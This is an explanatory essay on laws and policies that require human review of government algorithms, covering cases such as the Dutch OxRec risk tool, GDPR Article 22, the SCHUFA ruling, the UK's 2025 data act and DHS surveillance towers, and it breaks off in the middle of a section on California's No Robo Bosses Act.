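# Human Oversight Mandates and the Legitimation of Flawed Automated Decisions

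## What do human oversight mandates require, and why do governments adopt them?

A human oversight mandate is a legal or official requirement that a person review an automated output, or be able to change it, before or after it takes effect. Governments attach such mandates to software that helps officials decide who stays in jail before trial, which families to investigate for neglect, who gets welfare benefits and whose face matches a suspect's. The European Union, Canada, Kenya and Washington State all have mandates of some kind. They share the idea that software may inform a serious decision about someone as long as another person keeps some control over the decision. The idea's chief critic, Ben Green of the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that reviewers rarely correct the software's errors and that their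 presence makes flawed systems look acceptable.

### A Dutch risk score

When a Dutch court needs advice about a suspect or a convicted offender, a probation officer interviews the person, consults references and looks at judicial records. The officer also answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person's age, previous offences, education, health and other matters in OxRec, a tool from Oxford University. The tool weights the answers, adds them up and displays the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, a two-year probability of 50% or more appears as "high" risk, 30% to 49% as "medium" and anything lower as "low". For violent offences, the "high" band starts at 30%. The officer then writes the advice, which may depart from the score, and explains the choice.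 The person assessed, the prosecutor and the judge all receive the report. In the register, the probation service promises "always meaningful human intervention" and says the professional makes the final choice.

Probation officers have used OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, since 2018, the state secretary for justice told parliament (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that they used it in some 44,000 cases a year. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate announced that the tool had never predicted reoffending accurately and that its formulas had been swapped. OxRec had applied the model for prisoners to suspects and vice versa, according to NL Times (2026). *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) reports that about a quarter of recommendations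 contained a wrong risk assessment. The developer disputes a separate criticism, that the tool relies on old Swedish data. The probation service has paused its use of OxRec.

A percentage from the wrong formula looks like any other, and an officer who sees one client at a time has little to compare it with. The figure of a quarter does not show how often officers' own judgement cancelled out the error before it reached a judge.

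OxRec's percentage is a risk score, a number estimating how likely a person is to do something or have something happen to them. OxRec is decision support because officials formally make the decision. An automated decision is one that software makes with no human judgement on the individual case. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's recommendation.

A system can count as decision support and still encourage officials to agree with it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called IPIC that recommends action in immigration cases, and staff accept or reject each recommendation. The ministry told the ICO, the data protection regulator, that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", which is correct on the definitions above. But Privacy International, a campaign group that studied the training materials, found that officials have to explain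 their decision only when they reject a recommendation, which makes accepting less work.

Legitimation means making a system acceptable to the public, courts or politicians, whether or not it deserves acceptance. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) quotes the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that a thing gains legitimation from a framework in which people view it as right and proper. The thing need not actually be right. A welfare office could run an accurate, fair system that the public detests, or a bad one that nobody questions because a caseworker signs every letter. Whether the system deserves acceptance depends on how often it errs, whom its errors affect, and whether the agency should be doing this at all.

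### Rules and discretion

Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers apply general policy to particular people. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, and Green takes from him the "essential paradox" of their work. They must treat everyone alike, which requires rules, but also respond to the individual, which requires discretion, and more of one means less of the other. Discretion exposes people to the prejudices and whims of unelected officials, while rules fail in cases their drafters did not foresee, and public policy has many ambiguous and conflicting goals that rules cannot rank.

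Software gives rules more weight in government decisions. Green acknowledges that some algorithms predict policy-relevant outcomes more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. But systems in courts, schools, policing and welfare have also had notably high error rates, and a fixed formula cannot adapt to a case unlike those it was based on. Protesters have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Human review appears to solve this problem, since the software would provide consistency while officials used their judgement in cases where consistency would be unjust.

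Human oversight can combine the consistency of software with the discretion of officials only if officials override the software in some cases but not all, and choose the right ones. Officials who always follow the software exercise no discretion, and the software is redundant if they decide every case afresh.

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose software gets a share *e* of yes-or-no cases wrong, and a reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. Review then removes *e* × *h* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones, so it reduces the total only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The more accurate the software, the higher this ratio must be. If the software errs in a quarter of cases, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and if it errs in a tenth, more than nine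 times as likely.

Green finds the tension between rules and discretion starkest in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any decision.

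### What the mandates ask for

Green collected 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them into three types by the central principle each sets out for human involvement.

Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. They are modeled on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. Twelve of these laws also let the person ask for human intervention after the decision. Read literally, such restrictions do not cover OxRec, because an officer writes the advice.

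Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision whenever a federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact. Other documents of this type serve more to reassure than to regulate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls about child neglect and abuse, and the county told worried residents that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, acknowledged in its guide for practitioners that the algorithm can make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate.

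The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters recognised that a person can be present and contribute nothing. Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. None of the seven defines the term precisely. Green finds that together they suggest a reviewer who has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the system's output. Dutch probation officers plainly had the authority, but it is hard to believe they understood a tool that ran the wrong formula for years.

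These counts cover only the documents Green collected, not all oversight policies. Ten of the fourteen discretion documents concern the American tools, which he chose because they were controversial. He placed the EU's AI Act in the "meaningful" group when it was still a proposal, and it has since become law.

### The case for review

Crootof and colleagues, American law professors, list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. Some have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs. The serious arguments for mandates draw on about five of the nine.

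The plainest reason to require human oversight is that software makes mistakes and people can catch them. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Findings that involved a person were therefore wrong about half as often, though 44% is still a very high error rate for fraud accusations. The difference suggests that human involvement helped, but this was not an experiment, and the cases that reached investigators may have differed from the rest.

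The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of that 44%. In 72% of the reversals it had made by then in cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person was working in weeks when they claimed benefits. Because this was the agency's practice, an investigator could follow it faithfully and repeat the error.

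A score that is accurate on average can also be wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues imagine a medical risk calculator that assumes a blood transfusion will be available. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail for a Jehovah's Witness, who may refuse one. A doctor who knows the patient can correct for this. Binns (2022) goes further in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, arguing that only human judgement can serve individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. If he is right, more data will not enable a statistical model to provide individual justice, because such models generalise from earlier cases. Binns also notes that when officials apply their judgement unevenly, some people receive individual justice and others do not.

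Supporters who appeal to dignity object to treating people as bundles of data when their liberty or livelihood is at stake. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. In the strong version, having a human make the decision is itself what shows respect. In the weak version, which they find more palatable, respect depends on what the human does, such as considering context or hearing the person out. Evidence that reviewers perform badly undermines the weak version but hardly affects the strong one, although an official who approves files without reading them seems to show little respect.

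People who want to contest a decision need reasons to argue against and somebody to argue with. Many algorithmic systems cannot give satisfying reasons, whereas a citizen or a court can question an official, although the official may be rationalising. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, connects this concern to democratic legitimacy, citing the philosopher John Danaher's view that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate. Koulu also gives a more practical legal reason, that liability rules require a human being who can be held responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that reason where the official has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A statute that requires only a signature does not secure any of these conditions.

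Agencies may also cite human review to avoid disclosure requirements. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the US Department of Homeland Security of keeping AI tools out of the high-risk class by arguing that a human reviews their output. Froude is an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward and the piece is an opinion article, but the incentive is plausible because federal policy calls for strong disclosure about systems that drive decisions on rights and safety. Real review also takes staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports an IT official at the US Agriculture Department saying that cuts have made such review unsustainable.

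### Green's criticism

Policymakers seldom specify which of these jobs they want the human to do, and Crootof and colleagues point out that nobody can assess whether the human is doing the job if it isn't specified. Two years before Green, Koulu objected that EU policy papers on AI did not consider earlier research on the shortcomings of human control over automation.

Green's own criticism has two parts. The first is that people cannot perform the oversight the mandates require. They tend to defer to software even when it is wrong (automation bias), and when they do override it, they usually do so in the wrong cases. The second is that the mandates legitimise flawed systems, giving policymakers and the public a false sense of security and shifting the blame for harm from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

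Either part can be true without the other, although Green presents the second as following from the first. Reviewers might fail without reassuring anyone. And Green himself argues that even reviewers who corrected every error would make people more accepting of systems that violate rights regardless of their accuracy.

The two parts therefore need different evidence. Researchers can test the first by comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer, using experiments, court records of overrides, or audits like Michigan's. The second part concerns how other people respond to the reviewer's presence, which error rates cannot show. To test it, researchers have to find out whether people accept a decision more readily when a human has signed it, whether courts and legislatures approve systems because a human reviews the decisions, and who takes the blame when the system fails.

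## How did officials come to sign decisions that software has already made?

Many of the officials who now review software's output used to make the decisions themselves. Lipsky argued in 1980 that street-level bureaucrats' decisions, routines and ways of coping with heavy workloads "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A law may promise grants to students in need, but somebody has to judge whether a particular student is needy.

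*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how front-line staff in the Netherlands lost their discretion as their agencies computerised. It covers large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and excludes teachers, health workers and judges. In the first stage, the street-level bureaucracy, officials decide each case and computers at most keep the records. In the second, the screen-level bureaucracy, the computer assesses the case and officials enter the data or confirm the result. In the third, the system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases alone and discretion passes to the people who design it.

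### Student grants and speeding fines

Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept bad accounts, and they phoned students or their deans to ask how the studies were going. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could afford university.

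The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. To print decisions from a template, the department needed fixed categories of decision. With those categories it could assess more cases by a standard method, and once it knew which facts that method required, it could standardise the forms too. By the early 1980s the officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. According to Bovens and Zouridis they "merely pressed a button", though they were still formally responsible for assessing applications.

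A 1986 law set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and the officers were replaced by form processors, who typed in the students' forms. The computer decided each case, and a person looked at it only if the student objected. After another reorganisation, which began around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data. The remaining staff designed and maintained the systems, answered questions and handled objections. Politicians never openly debated whether they wanted this.

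Speeding fines changed much more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system at the same time. Now a camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers send out the fine. If the driver appeals, a public prosecutor is the first person to consider the case.

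The change in the law mattered as much as the computers. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now carries a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

### Who checks the designers?

Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this, because a grant no longer depends on an official's prejudices or on whether the student came by car. But somebody has to turn the statute into code, which means choosing definitions and deciding what vague terms mean. The designers of the student finance system built one interpretation of the travel-expense rules into the algorithm, and an administrative court rejected it. A misreading in the code can affect everyone to whom the rule applies, rather than only one official's clients.

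The Dutch state had spent decades building checks on front-line officials, including detailed statutes, a superior's signature, legal review, objection procedures and access to the courts. These checks suit people who apply general rules to individual cases. System designers come closer to writing the rules, which is a legislature's job, and Bovens and Zouridis ask who holds the designers to account. They also worry that a rigid system, which ignores everything unusual about a case, can be as arbitrary as a biased clerk.

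Most of the remedies Bovens and Zouridis suggest apply to the system as a whole. Before new rules take effect, parliament would see how the agency plans to translate them into software and which policy choices that involves. Auditors or a separate authority would inspect the systems afterwards, and agencies would publish their decision trees online so that citizens could check them and go to court. They also suggest countering rigidity with hardship clauses, panels of citizens who use the service, and a charter guaranteeing people that a member of staff will assess their situation on request.

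None of this requires an official to approve every decision, and a footnote in the article gives a reason to be wary of such a requirement. It cites research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on officials who used expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to a case. Decisions were legally much better when the system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it covered only part of it and officials relied on the system too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concede that the screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the worst of their three stages. A mandate that requires a person to confirm the computer's result puts an agency at roughly that stage.

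### Does discretion disappear?

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that the system-level agencies had grown. In 2014 software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications, and it decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, but the software selected which cases they saw, such as tax returns that matched a fraud rule or benefit applications for children born abroad. If the software wrongly treats a case as routine, officials in these agencies cannot correct the mistake unless the citizen complains.

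The discretion had moved to software developers and data analysts. At the traffic fine agency, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes to the systems, and managers approved or rejected them. Ministers and senior managers kept formal control. But the tax and child benefit systems had both been built up over many years, and even IT experts could not separate their decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. This is a problem for the earlier proposal to publish the decision trees, because agencies would first have to extract the rules.

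Other researchers doubt that front-line officials lose so much discretion. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, contrasts the "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or removes their discretion, with an "enablement thesis", that it can also help them. Zouridis and colleagues report an objection by Jorna and Wagenaar, who studied two Dutch cases and concluded that automation conceals discretion instead of shifting it. Staff still interpret and choose, but managers and lawyers now read reports and management data instead of talking to them, and lose sight of those choices. Officials who cannot change the formula may still be able to adjust its inputs.

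De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested the curtailment thesis with survey and factual data on 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with automated decision support felt they had less discretion and applied rules more strictly, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain the stricter style. They also took the views of others, such as colleagues, into account more, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that there was no evidence of curtailment, which seems too strong given that the inspectors reported having less freedom. Busch, in *The Role of Contextual Factors in the Influence of ICT*, studied a court and likewise found that technology affected discretion in more than one direction.

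These results are compatible with what happened to student grants. Inspectors visit a business and talk to the people who run it, so they learn things that are not in the system, whereas the officials who processed student grant forms had only the form. Discretion probably survives best where officials still gather some of the facts themselves. A reviewer who sees only what the software displays is much closer to the form processor than to the inspector.

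### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, examined three cases to find out whether keeping a person in the loop protects human rights. He calls a process quasi-automated if it is fully automated except for people who serve only as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism."

The law typically requires a partly self-driving car to have a human driver who can take over. Wagner cites research that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so they can do little in an emergency that develops faster. He argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for an accident.

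Border police use software that combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media, to estimate who might be a smuggler or a terrorist. Officers choose the probability at which they act, and in theory they may ignore a match. Wagner thinks they almost never do. Border guards in the EU have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and police forces want the searches done because the results help them calibrate the software. Officers can improve the system later by adding variables, such as whether the passenger paid in cash, but that does not help the person they already searched. Officers, unlike the software's developers, are personally liable for mistakes. Wagner's claims about what officers do and who is liable rest partly on conversations with people who know these systems, and he gives no figures for how often officers ignored a match.

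Wagner's remaining case is Facebook, whose contractors review posts that users or algorithms have flagged. They have a few seconds per item and little pay or training. Software decides which complaints reach them, and more software checks their answers for consistency. Wagner accepts that some of this work could not be automated at the time, but he suspects that Facebook also employed the reviewers to make it look as if people were in charge. His view of the motive is a guess, but the working conditions he describes would limit the reviewers' judgement whatever Facebook intended.

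Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Reviewers need enough time, suitable qualifications and all the relevant information. They need support, including psychological support if the material is disturbing. The system should fit the operator. Reviewers must have the authority to change a decision, and Wagner expects them to use it regularly. He treats heavy legal liability as a warning sign, because an organisation may want a person there mainly to take the blame.

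Wagner sets no thresholds, and some of the criteria can mislead if applied alone. If software is wrong in one case in a hundred, a perfect reviewer will override it that often. A careless reviewer who occasionally overrides it at random could have the same record, and an agency could tell the two apart only by finding out which outputs were wrong. Liability is a bad sign only when it exceeds the person's control over the decision. Surgeons can be liable for a great deal without rubber-stamping decisions, and Wagner says that people with more agency should accept more liability.

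In April 2019 Wagner told a Canadian House of Commons committee that people often spend three to five seconds looking over an automated decision and then declare, "Great, a human decided this". He said organisations do this to evade legal rules, many of which cover only fully automated decisions. But he also warned against assuming that human intervention alone would fix things, since people often decide badly too.

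In an editorial also called *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) return to reviewers' time, information and liability, and ask what options reviewers have. They want designers to go beyond simple "human approval" and combine the strengths of people and software. They also say that designers of early expert systems tried to minimise human intervention, and that failures such as racially biased COMPAS scores helped change that view. COMPAS is an odd example, because judges were already making the decisions.

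### A signature without discretion

The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s fits Wagner's definition well, and differs from an officer under a human oversight mandate mainly in how the role arose. The grants department computerised one step at a time until its officers had only a button left to press, and then it did without them. A mandate requires an agency to keep such a person or bring one back. Green lists the loss of discretion that Bovens and Zouridis described among the concerns behind such mandates.

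If the Dutch parliament had responded to that loss in 1987 by requiring an official to approve every student grant, the official would have had only a form and the computer's answer to work from. They might have caught a typing error, but they would not have known the student, as the old officers often did, and the 1986 law would have left them little to interpret. With enough time and training they could have checked more forms, but they still could not have made an exception that the law ruled out. Similarly, an official reviewing a speeding fine could not have reduced it for a driver who proved that the sign was missing. To let these officials use their judgement again, parliament would have had to change the grant and traffic rules as well as require a signature.

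## What counts as human involvement in law, and what does it exempt?

Suppose the EU's GDPR had applied to the Dutch grants department in the early 1980s. A student's rights would have depended on whether the officer who pressed the button was making a decision. If the computer was really deciding, the department would have needed a specific legal ground to let it, and the student might have been able to demand that a person look at the application. Neither rule would have applied if the officer was deciding. Several laws and policies likewise attach duties to decisions that software makes, so an agency can shed those duties by putting a person into the process.

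### "Solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and is "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on an authorising law instead, and people then depend mostly on the safeguards in that law. The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions, and requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and explain the logic involved.

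These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a bank's software refuses one loan applicant automatically, while a clerk looks at a second applicant's file and agrees with the software's refusal. The first applicant can insist that a person reconsider, but the second has no such right because a person has already considered the application. That is reasonable if the clerk read the file carefully. If the clerk only glanced at it for five seconds, the second applicant has received much the same decision as the first but has fewer rights to challenge it.

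Even when a clerk is involved, the bank must process personal data fairly and accurately, and the applicant can ask to see their data. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before risky processing. It covers significant decisions "based on" systematic automated evaluation and omits the word "solely". An organisation with a human reviewer may therefore have to assess the risks of its software even when Article 22 does not apply.

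European data protection authorities anticipated that organisations would invent human involvement to avoid Article 22. Their joint guidelines, finished in 2018, say that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines also tell organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

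An organisation's job descriptions can show that its reviewers have authority, and its training records suggest competence. Actual influence is harder to prove, because that requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided without the software, or at least how often and why reviewers depart from its output. The organisation is also the first to judge its own reviewers, and a person who doubts that judgement has to complain to a regulator or go to court, usually without knowing how long anyone spent on the file.

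### When the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice considered a related way around Article 22 in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

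If SCHUFA was right, OQ had no effective way to learn how the score was calculated, because the lender had made the decision but did not know the calculation, and SCHUFA knew it but had not made a decision. The Court rejected this division and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that lenders refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was low.

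After SCHUFA, an organisation cannot always escape Article 22 by having a person make the final decision after the score is produced. A court can look at how much the score determined the outcome, and the company that produced the score may owe duties to the person it scored. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

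The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Agreement rates help but, like the override rates in Wagner's criteria, they can look the same for careful and careless staff. The informative cases are those where the file contains a good reason to depart from the score. The ruling's application is also less certain when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court was worried about a gap between two organisations, and there is no such gap when a welfare office runs its own software. But it would be strange if the office could avoid the ruling by building the software itself.

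### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and says the Commission wanted to move away from the ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would have replaced people's right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement of when the decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

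A sensible argument supports the second change. A human could make almost any loan or insurance decision, given enough time. If that alone made automation unnecessary, companies could hardly ever use the contract exception. But *Assessment of the first draft*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that the Commission's version might make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. A company could come close to calling automation necessary because it is cheap.

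The Council, which represents the member states, first removed the amendment and then restored part of it. Its first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the amendment, and EDRi welcomed the deletion. By 17 April several governments had asked for a compromise. The presidency brought back a narrower amendment that kept the prohibition and its three exceptions, according to an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The clarification about contracts moved to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but is not binding. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets that move and calls the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's proposal on Article 22. He also notes that the Council's May draft returned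 to the "right not to be subject" wording, which preserves the approach in SCHUFA.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Four days later, Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that negotiations could not begin because the European Parliament still had no position. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees had largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

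Most of this dispute concerns when software may decide alone. The Commission's proposal and the Council's spring drafts all kept the word "solely", so decisions with real human involvement would stay outside Article 22. A wider contract exception might even reduce token review, because a lender that could openly automate its refusals would have less reason to pay clerks to sign them. Its customers would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

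### Britain's safeguards

Britain has already loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation that uses ordinary personal data no longer needs a contract, consent or an authorising law to let software make a significant decision. It must provide safeguards instead, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) reports that the safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. They give people the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

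These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even where AI materially influenced it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts a phrase from European regulators' guidelines into British statute. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

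The Home Office maintains that IPIC, its tool for recommending action in immigration cases, does not make automated decisions. If staff involvement is meaningful, Article 22C does not entitle a migrant to learn that IPIC recommended the action, or to ask for another person to look at it. Article 22C could apply if staff merely accept the recommendations, but to argue that they do, a migrant would need to know about the recommendation and how staff handled it.

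Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the definition of human involvement in a report of 14 September 2026, saying that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

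Independence is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy, because a reviewer normally sees the recommendation before or while reading the file and is probably influenced by it. "Simply shaped" suggests that a reviewer may give the output some weight but must also have other grounds for the decision. The committee can hardly mean to rule out all influence, because then there would be no point in giving officials the recommendation. An agency could make the other grounds easier to show by asking officials to record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. The committee's report does not change the law, and neither it nor the Act provides a number or procedure that would settle a disputed case.

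Huq looks for protection in older public law. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools. The secretary thought the council could not select pupils for those schools in time because teachers threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could select them without the teachers' help. The case established that a public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for its decision.

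Huq argues that this duty applies when an official relies on AI, and that the authority employing the official should then examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. This approach is attractive because it does not depend on whether a person was involved. It also puts the burden on the authority rather than the individual official, which is better because the Dutch probation service could have tested OxRec far more easily than any of its officers could.

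The duty is weak, though, because authorities mainly decide for themselves how much to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks it can already require more where an authority relies heavily on a system. Huq is proposing how judges should apply the duty and does not claim that they have settled the question. Even if judges agree with Huq, a person has to discover that AI was involved and then bring a case, whereas under Article 22C they would have been told about the decision at the start.

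### Homeland Security's surveillance towers

American federal policy uses a different threshold. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Froude explains that agencies must assess these systems' effects on privacy and civil rights, train staff adequately, let affected people appeal and let the public comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements. The memorandum largely carried over protections from the Biden administration.

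On its face, "a principal basis" covers more than "solely". An officer can make the final decision, consider other evidence and still use the software's output as a principal basis. Because the phrase uses "a" rather than "the", a decision could also have two principal bases, such as the software's output and the officer's own inquiries.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI uses, with reasons for how it classifies them. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but DHS concluded that several of its tools in those categories were not. According to Froude's summary, DHS's reason was that it did not fully rely on the tools' outputs when it made decisions or took action.

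One of these tools is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, a system from the defence company Anduril that DHS uses at the border. A camera scans the landscape, and software detects people, vehicles and animals. If the software classifies an object as probably a person, it alerts border agents. DHS says in the inventory that the system is not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an ...".

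There is a reasonable case for that classification. The tower detects a person but does not identify them, determine whether they crossed unlawfully or decide what should happen to them. Agents have to do that after the alert, and they need grounds beyond the camera's detection to arrest anyone. DHS has also published its reasoning, so outsiders can dispute it.

Froude replies that DHS has focused on the wrong decision. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where the department sends armed officers. An alert is a principal basis for sending officers, even if it is not one for an arrest. Froude adds that encountering agents can itself have a significant effect on a migrant's rights and safety. Whether the towers are high-impact therefore depends mostly on whether sending agents to someone is an action with a significant effect, and human review after they arrive is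 irrelevant to that question.

Agents can correct a false alert by looking at the image or going to the place. They have much less chance of correcting the error when the software misses a person, because it gives them nothing to review. That could matter for the safety of someone injured or lost in the desert, although the department may have other ways of finding them.

Froude goes further than this example requires, arguing that people cannot review an AI output independently of its influence, and so treats any output an agent has seen as part of the basis for what the agent does next. But being part of the basis for an action does not make something a principal basis. If it did, nearly every tool that gave an official relevant information would be high-impact, and the word "principal" would be redundant. The better objection is that if DHS asks whether it "fully" relied on an output,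 it is applying something close to the GDPR's "solely" to a memorandum that uses broader words.

DHS could have classified the towers as high-impact and had its chief AI officer waive the requirements that didn't suit them, such as an appeal procedure, which is hard to imagine for an alert. It would then have had to defend each waiver separately. Instead, it classified the towers as not high-impact and avoided all the high-impact safeguards, including the impact assessment, which seems feasible for a surveillance system.

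### "Primarily" in California

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, tries to solve the same drafting problem for employment. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), drawing on law firms' summaries, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 and that its main rules take effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information before the employer acts on it.

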